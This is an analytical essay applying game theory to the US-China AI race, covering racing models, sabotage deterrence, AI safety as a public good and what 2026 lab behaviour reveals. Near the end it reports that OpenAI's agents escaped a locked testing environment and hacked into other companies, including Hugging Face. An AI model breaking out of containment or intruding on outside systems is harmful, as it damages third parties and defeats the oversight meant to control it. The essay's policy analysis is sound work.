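Roussel and colleagues say the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are nearly equal. Goldstein and Salib (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in their Lawfare article on truces, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They imagine a ten-mile footrace whose winner gets $50 million and whose loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners side by side at the start should agree to cancel the race.

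The same thing happens in the superintelligence model if the countries can cancel their projects. When C is 0, a failed project forfeits the prize but does no other harm. If cancelling is worth 0.5 to each country, tied countries would both cancel, because racing is worth only 0.43 to each. A leader with an 88 per cent chance of winning would refuse, because it expects 0.75 from the race. Goldstein and Salib also assume that countries dislike risk, which gives evenly matched rivals another reason to want a deal.

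But wanting a deal means preferring mutual restraint to mutual racing (R > P), which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. To keep the deal, each side must also prefer mutual restraint to racing while the other holds back (R > T). Goldstein and Salib recognise that each country would worry about a secret project in the other. They propose a joint laboratory, with one American and one Chinese chief executive, that would remain the best in the world. A country that cheated would then start from behind, which would lower T.

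The formulas of Roussel and colleagues favor a truce between equals more than their description suggests. A mutual pause is stable in a tie once C reaches 1.6, but when the leader is 0.2 ahead, C must reach 3.56. Racing while the rival pauses raises a country's chance of winning by 32 percentage points in a tie, and a laggard's by only 26. But the laggard also wins less often, so it is less likely to cause a catastrophe, which makes racing more attractive to it than to a country in a tie. Mutual racing, however, stays stable in a tie until C reaches 8.9. A truce between equals is therefore easier to keep, but harder to start without trust.

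The disagreement is also about what countries gain from being ahead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, one country wins, and a little extra capability matters most when the two countries are level. Goldstein and Salib consider a race with "momentum", in which each further step ahead is worth more than the last. An AI system 5 per cent better than the rival's might bring an extra 5 per cent of world output, while one 10 per cent better might bring an extra 20 per cent. In such a race, a country gains least from its first steps ahead of a level rival. Small leads could still be worth fighting for if they grow into large ones, but Goldstein and Salib reply that an evenly matched rival can keep pace by investing as much.

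### Knowing how far the rival has got

Countries in a race may not know whether it is close. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the founding model of such races. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level, and more safety slows it down. The team with the greatest capability minus safety always wins, and its safety level is the chance that everyone avoids disaster. The danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, surprisingly, when they know more about each other.

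To see why, suppose two teams know each other's capability. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − η to a team, where η measures hostility. The laggard will cut safety until winning is worth no more to it than losing, which happens at 1 − η times the leader's safety level. The leader stays in front only if its safety level exceeds the laggard's by no more than its lead, Δ. It therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, a lead of 0.45 leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and a tie makes disaster certain.

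If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can guess it is probably ahead and take more care. Disaster then comes mainly when both teams are weak. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, disaster comes whenever they are closely matched, even if both are strong. When capabilities vary widely, two teams are more likely to be closely matched than to both be weak, so secrecy is safer.

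This result depends on the better team always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck through a quantity they call decisiveness, m. If k is a team's capability minus its safety level, team 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

When m is 0, each side is equally likely to win the race, and as m grows without limit the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues. At m = 6, being 0.1 ahead gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that in their main example, where η is 0.9, open information is more dangerous than secrecy when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6.

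When teams in a close race know each other's capabilities, cutting corners is very tempting if it decides the winner, but much less so if luck also matters. As luck matters more, both teams quickly become more careful. They respond more slowly when capabilities are secret, because the gap between the likely winner and loser is usually wide enough that a little luck changes few results. Teams that don't even know their own capability are never more reckless than teams that do, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help.

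Decisiveness can rise as a technology matures. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could work. The United States spent heavily on the Manhattan Project and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It hurried partly because it was uncertain about Germany. Einstein, who had written to President Roosevelt about the bomb, later said that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail.

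Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with four other cases.

| | The gap is small | The gap is large |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals' progress is secret** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | The missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| **Rivals' progress is public** | The space race: high risk | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race is a doubtful example. The US Air Force privately thought that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 and the Soviets only four. Under the model, this should have calmed the Americans, yet they had more than 1,000 by 1965. The cases also involve different dangers, from laboratory accidents to a larger stock of missiles, so they illustrate the model better than they test it.

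The finding suggests that inspections to verify an AI agreement could encourage both sides to cut corners if the agreement broke down, because the inspections may reveal that the race is close. The effect would be worst if more computing power brought predictable gains, because a small lead would then be more decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's safety level matters as much as the winner's, each country loses speed by being cautious, while its rival shares the benefit. When η is 0.9 and neither team is informed about capabilities, safety falls to 55 per cent of its earlier level, unless it was already at the maximum.

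### How soon the prize arrives

Abraham and colleagues also extend RAND's model to a race that lasts many rounds. In each round AGI arrives with probability h and the race ends. Otherwise both countries collect an ordinary return on their AI and continue. Let u be a country's return per round when both are careful, and v its return when it accelerates alone. (The letters here differ from RAND's, which would clash with those above.) If each country must keep the same pace throughout, mutual care is stable when

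(h / (1 − h)) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < u − v

As in the one-round model, (0.5 − x)(A − B) is what accelerating adds to a country's expected prize. Subtracting c, the danger that accelerating creates, gives what a country gains by having accelerated when AGI arrives. The factor h/(1 − h) is the chance that AGI arrives divided by the chance of another ordinary round. It is one ninth when h is 0.1, and 1 when h is 0.5. The right-hand side is what a country gains in an ordinary round by being careful instead of accelerating.

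With the earlier values (A = 100, B = 40, x = 0.3), accelerating adds 12 to the expected prize. If c is 5, the net gain is 7, and countries will stay careful only if careful development earns about 0.8 more per round than accelerating when h is 0.1, or 7 more when h is 0.5. If c is 20, the net gain is −8, and countries will stay careful even if accelerating earns up to 0.9 more per round when h is 0.1, or up to 8 more when h is 0.5.

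Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is less likely to arrive soon, but in their formula this is true only if c is small. If c is large, a distant AGI weakens the main reason for restraint and gives more weight to the returns countries collect in the meantime. Those returns may well favour acceleration, since a developer that releases products sooner can usually sell more of them.

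Countries can do better if they respond to what the other has done. In another version of the model, both stay careful until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Ignoring differences in the ordinary returns, this threat deters a country from accelerating first if c is greater than h(0.5 − x)(A − B). When c is 5, which makes the one-round model a prisoner's dilemma, the threat works as long as h is below about 0.42. A country that accelerates first gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it faces the resulting danger whenever AGI arrives.

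The calculation assumes that the rival notices cheating within one round. If h is 0.1 and the rival needs five rounds, the chance that AGI arrives before it notices is 41 per cent, which is just low enough to sustain cooperation. A sixth round raises the chance to 47 per cent and makes cheating worthwhile. A nuclear power that discovers cheating late can still build more weapons, but in AI the race may already be over.

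Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) study the time scale differently in *To regulate or not*, simulating a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well. Some are always careful, some always careless, and some start carefully and then copy their opponent's last move. Careless developers work f times as fast but have a probability r of a setback that makes them lose everything.

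When the final prize is near and very large, smaller gains along the way hardly matter. Two careful developers share the prize equally, so R = 1/2. Two careless ones also share it, but they work f times as fast and lose it with probability r, so P = f(1 − r)/2 per unit of time. A careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one, so T = f(1 − r) and S = 0. With f at 1.5, these payoffs produce three different games, depending on r.

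| Risk of a setback, r | Game | Zone named by Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Deadlock | Innovation |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Prisoner's dilemma | Dilemma |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | Assurance game, trust required above one half | Dilemma |
| Above 0.78 | Assurance game, trust required below one half | Compliance |

Han and colleagues derive the outer boundaries, 1 − 1/f and 1 − 1/(3f). They argue that regulation helps only in the dilemma zone, where everyone would gain from safety but carelessness spreads. At lower risks, speed is better for both society and the developer, and at higher risks developers are careful anyway. When more than two teams compete, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because it is more likely that at least one team is careless.

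In the simulations, careful developers take over when the prize is so distant that the gains from each round matter more, even if the risk of a setback is 0.6. Han and colleagues warn that developers may then be too cautious and that society could gain from encouraging some risk. The simulated developers copy whoever succeeds, which resembles an industry of competing companies more than two governments. In the main version, a setback harms only the careless developer, though the results hold when the others share the harm.

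### Threatening to sabotage the project

In all these models, countries can get ahead of their rivals but cannot slow them down. In Root's games they can do both, and in the first game they end up sabotaging each other. A country that cared only about its own growth would not spend resources on slowing a rival, so the countries in this game must care at least somewhat about who is ahead.

The game depends on how much weight each country gives to its rival's growth, as a simple example (not Root's own) shows. Two economies each grow by 4. Sabotage costs 1 and takes 2 from the rival, and each country values its own growth minus three-quarters of the other's. A country's payoff is then 1.5 if it alone sabotages (T), 1 if neither does (R), 0.25 if both do (P) and −0.25 if only its rival does (S), which is a prisoner's dilemma. If a country subtracted less than half of its rival's growth, it would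 not sabotage. If both countries subtracted all of it, they would gain nothing from a truce.

Repetition worsens the rivalry in Root's games but can sustain cooperation in RAND's. One possible reason is that Root's countries may acquire what the paper calls "wonder weapons". A country that expects to lose its ability to retaliate cannot rely on punishing its rival later, so it has more reason to act now. In Root's last game, accumulating dangers could change this, including misuse, AI systems with the wrong goals and the spread of the technology. The two countries would then cooperate on keeping AGI out of other hands.

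Another proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would use the threat of sabotage to prevent a race. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* compares it to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the others with AI could expect them to attack its project before it succeeded. They might quietly corrupt the training of an AI system or bomb a data centre. Katzke and Futerman treat such attacks as a reason not to race, while MAIM would use them to enforce restraint.

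*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the argument that China would sabotage an American project to avoid losing its power, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The argument leads to a prediction that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, and a recommendation that the two countries slowly increase their capabilities together, each still under threat from the other. The prediction could be right even if the recommendation is too dangerous.

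Whether MAIM is an assurance game or chicken depends on whether the threat is credible. Suppose a country's payoff is 5 if it dominates the other and −5 if it is dominated. War lowers each country's payoff by 20, and running a project lowers a country's payoff by 1. An attack on a project has a 70 per cent chance of stopping it.

If an attack has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war, the threatened country expects −3.5 from attacking and −5 from submitting, so it will attack. The country with the project therefore expects −1.5 if it continues, compared with 0 if neither side builds. The threat has lowered T from 4 to −1.5, below R, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. A country that is sure its rival will hold back now wants to hold back too, as in an assurance game.

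If the chance of war is 20 per cent, attacking is worth −5.5 to the threatened country, so it would rather submit. But the country with the project would get −3.5 if attacked, so it should stop the project if it believes the threat. Each side now wants to convince the other that it will not give way, as in a game of chicken. In IAPS's version, China stands firm and the United States yields, but the payoffs allow the reverse equally well.

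MAIM is therefore an attempt to create an assurance game, but it becomes chicken when the threatened country would rather submit than risk war. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, draws a similar distinction between building nuclear weapons, which it presents as a prisoner's dilemma, and deciding whether to use them, which it presents as a stag hunt on certain assumptions.

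*the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the prize from superintelligence could be large enough to make defying a threat of sabotage worthwhile, whereas nobody expects to gain from starting a nuclear war that ends in retaliation. In the example with a 10 per cent chance of war, suppose dominance is worth 20 to the winner and −20 to the loser. Continuing is then worth 3 even though an attack is certain, and the other side would still rather attack than submit. One side therefore continues and the other attacks, even though both foresee this outcome.

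With these numbers, deterrence works only if the prize is worth more than about 3 and less than 10. The threatened country would not risk a war to stop the project if the prize were below that range, and the other country would risk one to finish it if the prize were above it. If better-protected data centres reduced an attack's chance of success to 50 per cent, the range would shrink to between 4 and 6. If attacks always worked, no prize would be large enough to justify continuing the project. The threatened country must also see the project in time, so MAIM depends on the kind of open information that makes very decisive races more dangerous.

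*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr's essay for RAND, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience would make falling behind less disastrous. In the original example, if being dominated were worth −2 instead of −5, the threatened country would no longer attack, because attacking would be worth −2.6. War would be less likely, but the leader would also have less fear of sabotage, and racing alone would again be worth 4. Mutual restraint would then need another basis, such as a shared fear of losing control.

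## Is AI safety a global public good, and of what kind?

Models of the AI race leave out most countries, yet an AI system that nobody could control might harm people even in countries with no AI industry. In September 2024, leading AI scientists from China and the West met in Venice and agreed that the global nature of the risks makes it "necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, describes this as the first time such scientists from East and West had agreed on common ground for regulating AI.

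Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) make the full case that AI safety is a global public good in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A company pays to make its own AI systems safer, but the catastrophe this helps prevent would also have hurt its competitors and people abroad. They can't be excluded from that protection, and their benefiting from it leaves no less for anyone else. Companies and governments therefore have a reason to free ride, and together they spend too little on safety. The paper compares safe AI with a stable climate and the eradication of disease, and its authors think the comparison could help justify public funding and international coordination.

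Blomquist and colleagues do not claim that everything involved in AI safety is a public good. Chips, research money and specialists are scarce, and whoever has them can withhold them. Knowledge is harder to withhold. A company can patent a technique or keep it secret for a while, but Blomquist and colleagues expect it to influence the whole field eventually, partly because AI researchers have usually published their work openly.

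Much of the paper is about the drawbacks of treating AI safety as a global public good. A handful of companies and governments cause most of the danger, and calling safety everyone's responsibility could let them avoid their own. Companies that have to share their safety advances may invest less in safety. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules will keep them from developing their own AI, just as many feared that limits on emissions would keep them from industrialising. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so governments may not want rivals to have it. The paper's 16 authors come from China, Europe, the Gulf and the United States, and they do not all agree with every point.

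People who call AI safety a public good also mean different things by "AI safety". The Venice scientists mainly meant technical safeguards and ways to verify them. A declaration signed at the UN the same month treated scientific understanding of AI as the public good, while a Chinese report released in Shanghai focused on the ability to govern AI. A country might eagerly contribute to one of these and rely on other countries to provide another.

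### How separate efforts add up

Suppose three countries put 9, 6 and 1 units of effort into a public good. If the total counts, as with emissions cuts, the world gets 16. If only the largest effort counts, as when one country deflects an asteroid, it gets 9. If the smallest effort counts, as when a disease survives in the one country that fails to vaccinate, it gets 1. The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared these aggregation rules in 1983. The table shows how much of the good the world gets if one country adds two units.

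| What counts | Now | Added to the 9 | Added to the 6 | Added to the 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | 16 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| The best effort | 9 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| The weakest effort | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

When only the weakest effort counts, 13 of the 16 units achieve nothing. The most active country would do better to give two of its units to the least active one, because efforts of 7, 6 and 3 would produce 3 from the same total. This works if the least active country is poor, but if it simply cares less, it may take the help and cut its own spending.

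The rule also affects who is tempted to free ride. The earlier public good that needed both players followed the weakest-effort rule and produced an assurance game. Suppose that a contributor still gives up 3, but one contribution brings the full benefit of 4 to both players and a second adds nothing. A player who contributes gets 1 whatever the other does, while one who doesn't gets 4 if the other contributes and 0 otherwise. Each would prefer the other to contribute but would rather contribute than go without, much as in chicken.

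If the cost rises to 5, neither player will provide the good alone, although both would gain from sharing the cost. They can solve this with a contract under which neither pays unless both do. Best-effort goods therefore often need an agreement on funding, but they seldom need one that punishes cheating.

Scott Barrett reaches a similar conclusion in *Why Cooperate?*. AI Impacts (2016) reproduces the book's classification of global public goods and applies it to AI. Barrett adds two categories to the three rules: coordination, where countries need to do the same thing, and mutual restraint, where they need to refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. He expects enforcement to be hard for mutual restraint and for goods that depend on the sum of countries' efforts, and usually hard for weakest-effort goods, unless countries need only coordinate. Mutual restraint overlaps with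 the other categories, since a country that cuts emissions is also refraining from something. The game still depends on whether one violation ruins the good or merely reduces it.

AI Impacts considers a future in which governments rather than companies lead the development of superintelligence. It classes the technical problem of making such a system safe as a best-effort good, like asteroid defence, and thinks some government would probably make a serious attempt to solve it if there were no race. Sharing the benefits requires mutual restraint, because each government could try to build a system that served only its own country or its leaders' allies. Fear that others will do this starts the race, so a failure of restraint can also ruin the technical work.

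### Taking AI safety apart

The Venice scientists asked for research funds that would eventually amount to a third of global spending on AI research and development, a minimum set of safety measures in every state, incident reports, and safety frameworks that governments would mutually recognise. These goods differ in how individual efforts combine to produce them and in how easily someone can leave the work to others.

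| Good | What counts | Can the providers exclude others? | Who is tempted to leave it to others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | Mostly the best effort | Not after publication | Anyone who can wait for another lab's results |
| Keeping dangerous systems under control and safe from thieves | Often the weakest effort | No | Developers that save time or money by taking risks |
| Incident reports | The sum | Yes, by sharing them only with members | Labs that would be embarrassed by their own failures |
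| Shared test standards | Doing the same thing | Yes, but they have little reason to | Hardly anyone, once most have adopted them |

A leading AI company needs its own systems to work, so it may do a lot of safety research whether or not others help. Blomquist and colleagues use Olson's term "privileged group" for actors that gain enough from a public good to provide it alone, and suggest that some states may be in this position. But a company may keep its results from rivals even though sharing them would take almost no money or effort. Research also builds on earlier research, so the sum of many small contributions matters as well as the best one.

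Preventing model theft closely fits the weakest-effort rule. If several companies have equally dangerous models, a thief needs to break into only the least secure one, so extra security at the others is wasted. Each company therefore has more reason to pay for good security if it expects the others to do so. Developers may also take the problem elsewhere by relocating to countries with laxer rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight".

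Accidents are different, because several developers can each cause one. Suppose that two developers each carry a 5 per cent risk of causing a disaster in which each would lose 100, and that either can remove its own risk by taking more care. If the other developer is perfectly safe, taking care is worth 5. If the other has not removed its risk, taking care is worth only 4.75, because a disaster might happen anyway. A developer's choice therefore depends on the other's only if taking care costs between 4.75 and 5. At any higher cost it will not take care, although it would still benefit if the other did.

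Now suppose each careless developer has a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Taking care is worth 90 if the other developer is safe but only 9 if it is not, so any cost of care between 9 and 90 produces an assurance game. Small accident risks add up, as emissions do, and encourage free riding. Large ones follow the weakest-effort rule, because a developer gains little from being careful if another is almost certain to cause a disaster. RAND's assumption that one racer causes all the extra danger is an extreme case of that rule.

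Incident reports are the easiest of these goods to protect from free riders. Suppose that five labs each have a failure to report. Reporting it embarrasses the lab, a loss of 2, but helps the other four avoid the same mistake, a gain of 1 for each. If all five report, each has a net gain of 2. A lab that stays silent but reads the other four reports gains 4. If the labs share reports only with those that contribute, the silent lab gains nothing and does better to join. This gives the labs the kind of leverage that nuclear rivals have over each other, though a lab can still report its trivial failures and hide the serious ones. Outsiders will also repeat mistakes that the reports could have helped them avoid.

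Test standards cause less conflict than rules about release. In *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a paper written with Seth Baum, de Neufville (2021) explains that individual and group interests mostly align in coordination problems, such as developing common AI platforms, and diverge in competitive races. Companies that use the same test can compare their results, and none gains much by using a different one. They may still argue about which test to choose, because each would like one that its own models pass. A rule against releasing models that fail the test would cost companies revenue, so they could agree on how to measure danger and still disagree about what to do about it.

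According to de Neufville, interests are usually easiest to align when providers can exclude people from a good but one person's use leaves plenty for others. The incident reports fit this description. De Neufville and Baum consider government regulation, private markets and voluntary organisation as solutions, and expect no single one to work for every AI problem. Blomquist and colleagues similarly warn against negotiating treaties over safety measures that one organisation could carry out alone, and against concentrating on individual companies when a measure needs international coordination. They note that rules for nuclear and aviation safety began within countries and spread from there. That path suits test standards better than protection against theft, where a country that has not yet joined can undo what the others have achieved.

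### When safety research buys speed

Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox" in which some safety measures make AI more capable, and others work only if the AI is already quite capable. They think developers can keep capability research separate from some safety work, including monitoring tools, test protocols, incident plans and ways to shut a system down. Research on making AI systems reliable, or on getting them to pursue the goals their developers intended, is harder to separate.

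*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of models that write out their reasoning before answering, which perform better and are easier for people to oversee. Companies have a commercial reason to develop such methods, which reduces free riding. But a government may want to keep its rivals from getting a method that makes every model more capable, so the same overlap between safety and capability that encourages companies to do the research can discourage them from sharing it.

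Even safety research that doesn't advance capabilities can fail to make the world safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses a hypothetical case to introduce a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. Researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems safe and tell every company and government about it, but several years later, newly released systems are as dangerous as before. The reason is risk compensation, in which people take more risks when an activity becomes safer. Seat belts may encourage faster driving, but they usually still save lives. Competing companies have a stronger reason than drivers to trade the added safety for speed or performance.

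A simpler model than theirs shows how competition can completely cancel out the benefit of a safety breakthrough. Two labs each choose a level of performance, x, between 0 and 10. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the combined performance, and only the winner releases its system. That system causes a disaster with probability kx, where k is the risk per unit of performance. For each lab, winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − η, and a disaster is worth 0, where η again measures hostility.

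If neither lab has reached the upper limit of 10, both choose a performance level at which the chance of disaster is

kx = η / (2 + η)

The result does not depend on k. If research halves k, each lab doubles x and the chance of disaster stays the same. This holds only until the labs reach the limit, because they then can't turn extra safety into performance.

| Risk per unit of performance, k | Fierce rivals (η = 1): performance | Chance of disaster | Milder rivals (η = 0.5): performance | Chance of disaster |
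|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 33% | 4 | 20% |
| 2.5% | 10 | 25% | 8 | 20% |
| 2% | 10 | 20% | 10 | 20% |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10% |

Halving k from 5 to 2.5 per cent helps the fierce rivals, who were already close to the limit, but not the milder ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a similar result with a richer model of two states. When the states are more hostile, safety improvements start to reduce overall risk earlier, because hostile states are already using the most dangerous version of the technology they can build. This is not an argument for hostility, since hostile states also start from a much higher level of risk.

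It is uncertain how much a real safety breakthrough would reduce the total risk. In the simple model it wouldn't reduce it at all, because risk rises in proportion to performance. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a safety improvement can raise the total risk. Modeling Cooperation finds that this can also happen in the model by Trager and colleagues, but considers it very unlikely in practice because it depends on restrictive assumptions. The model by Trager and colleagues also assumes that safety research doesn't raise the limit on performance. If it did, even companies already at the limit would give up some of the extra safety for better performance.

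An agreement on speed would make safety research more valuable. If the milder rivals agreed to keep performance at 4, halving k would reduce the chance of disaster from 20 to 10 per cent. Without such an agreement, a government that paid for the research could lose the benefit if its rival and its own companies responded by raising performance.

Subsidies have a similar problem. In the model from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper computing power can make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more of it. A funder that can charge developers different prices could instead subsidize one of them so heavily that its competitor no longer finds a risky race worthwhile. That could work within one country's industry, but China would hardly accept it as a way to settle a race with the United States.

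### How many developers must a deal cover?

If each developer independently carries a 5 per cent risk of causing a disaster, the chance of avoiding one is 95 per cent with one developer, 90 per cent with two and 60 per cent with ten. For ten developers to be as safe together as two, each would have to reduce its risk to about 1 per cent. The calculation exaggerates the risk added by each extra developer if developers share the same flaws, because their failures then tend to coincide. If they always failed together, the risk from ten would be the same 5 per cent as from one.

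Having more developers may also increase the pressure to hurry. In the simple model above, when rivalry is fierce, the chance of disaster rises from 33 per cent with two labs to 47 per cent with ten, even though only one lab releases its system. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites another model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry's resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

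Suppose the United States and China each have one developer and agree on safeguards that eliminate the danger from both. The table shows how much this helps if each developer elsewhere still poses a 5 per cent risk.

| Developers in the world | Chance of no disaster without a deal | With a perfect two-power deal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 86% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 86% |
| 10 | 60% | 66% |

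If the aim is a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, a deal between the two powers is enough when two developers remain outside it, but not when three do. If each outsider had only a 1 per cent chance of causing disaster, the deal would be enough with ten. With more outsiders, the deal still helps, as a small climate treaty cuts some emissions, but the two powers can no longer reach their aim alone.

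Companies within the United States and China do not count as outsiders, however many there are, if their governments can make them comply. For now, those two countries have most of the necessary hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The remaining 18 per cent or so is more than China's share but is spread across many countries. Some of it probably belongs to American companies, which would give Washington influence over it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

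A country's share of the world's computing power is an imperfect guide to whether it can build dangerous AI. Export controls are supposed to keep the best chips out of China, yet Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. Later developers may also need less hardware. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scores slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines many tests. According to Epoch AI, training Kimi K2.5 took about one-eleventh as much computation as training GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. If such reductions continue, a country with a few per cent of the world's computing power could reach a dangerous capability not long after the leaders.

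Kimi K2.5 is also an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the numbers the model learnt in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or modify a copy, and no government can recall the copies. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that it is almost twice what public tests show.

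A lag of four to eight months would leave little time to prepare. If a closed model gained a dangerous capability in January, anyone with enough hardware might have the same capability by the summer. A deal that made American and Chinese companies train their models carefully but let them publish the weights would therefore do little to prevent misuse. Many leading open-weight models come from companies in those two countries, so their governments could extend the deal to cover publication. But they could not do much about a model that was already public, which developers in a third country could build on.

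Outsiders can also weaken a deal before they build anything. In *The Manhattan Trap*'s example, the government would hold back only if it was more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build superintelligence. If it fears other builders just as much, it must be that sure that none of them will build it. Suppose it trusts China completely and thinks each capable outsider is 95 per cent likely to hold back. The chance that nobody else builds superintelligence is just above 90 per cent with two outsiders but 86 per cent with three, so with three the government would go ahead with its project even though China was keeping its word.

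## What do governments and companies reveal about the game they think they are in?

Two companies racing each other may be in a prisoner's dilemma or stuck in the bad equilibrium of an assurance game, and the two look the same from outside. Telling them apart requires knowing what a company or government would do if it were sure its rivals were holding back, and none has yet had that assurance. The evidence from 2026 is therefore mostly offers, refusals, short pauses and the reasons people gave for them.

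| What an actor does | Game it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to hold back if others do, and lets them check | Assurance game | It expects the others to refuse |
| Races although it is sure its rival is holding back | Prisoner's dilemma or chicken | It privately doubts the monitoring |
| Refuses mutual restraint even with full verification | Deadlock | It is bargaining for better terms |
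| Holds back whatever others do | Harmony | The restraint costs it almost nothing |

Harmony is a game in which each side does best by showing restraint, whether the other side shows restraint or races.

Some of this behaviour is better evidence than the rest. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Seeing the company race when its rivals are racing should not change that estimate, because it would race in either game. If nine in ten companies in an assurance game would publicly offer to slow down together, but six in ten in a prisoner's dilemma would too, an offer should raise the observer's confidence that it is an assurance game only from 50 to 60 per cent. Agreeing to outside inspections is stronger evidence, because inspectors could expose a company that later cheated. If half the companies in an assurance game would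 agree, but only one in ten in a prisoner's dilemma, agreement should raise the observer's confidence from 50 to 83 per cent.

### Companies that would slow down together

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, warned that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors with little human help. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), it was the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development. Its conditions, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, require several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to agree to stop on the same terms, and each lab to be able to verify that the others have stopped.

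Those are the conditions a player in an assurance game would set. The offer also carried little risk, since nobody could meet them at the time. Anthropic said it would help build the systems needed for a credible pause but gave no specifics, and OpenAI argued for a different approach in the same week, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A Lawfare article by Nicholas Felstead added that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. If a company expects the law to block a pause, it risks little by promising to join one.

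In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The world currently "lacks" these tools, in the words quoted by Fortune (2026). The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* while endorsing their request. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country could slow things down alone.

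Axios calls this "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone might be safer if all slowed down together, but any lab or country that slowed alone would risk defeat. That description fits an assurance game equally well, because it leaves open whether a lab would still race if it knew the others had slowed down. The signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure", which would ease if their competitors slowed down too, so their explanation suggests an assurance game.

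But employees do not decide for their companies, and an engineer who fears a catastrophe may rank the outcomes differently from an investor who wants a return. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave at least some evidence that the company's leadership shared the employees' view. He said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that pacing development as models became more capable was probably in everyone's interest.

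In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. OpenAI did not wait for anyone else to pause first, but after such an accident a company has its own reasons to stop, since it could be blamed for the next one. Even if competitors kept training in the meantime, that would not show they were in a prisoner's dilemma, because OpenAI had given them no reason to think the pause would last.

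In other cases that summer, companies had little choice but to hold back models. Fortune reports that Anthropic withdrew two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of a model after officials became concerned about its capabilities. These cases therefore don't show what the companies wanted.

### Three steps at three prices

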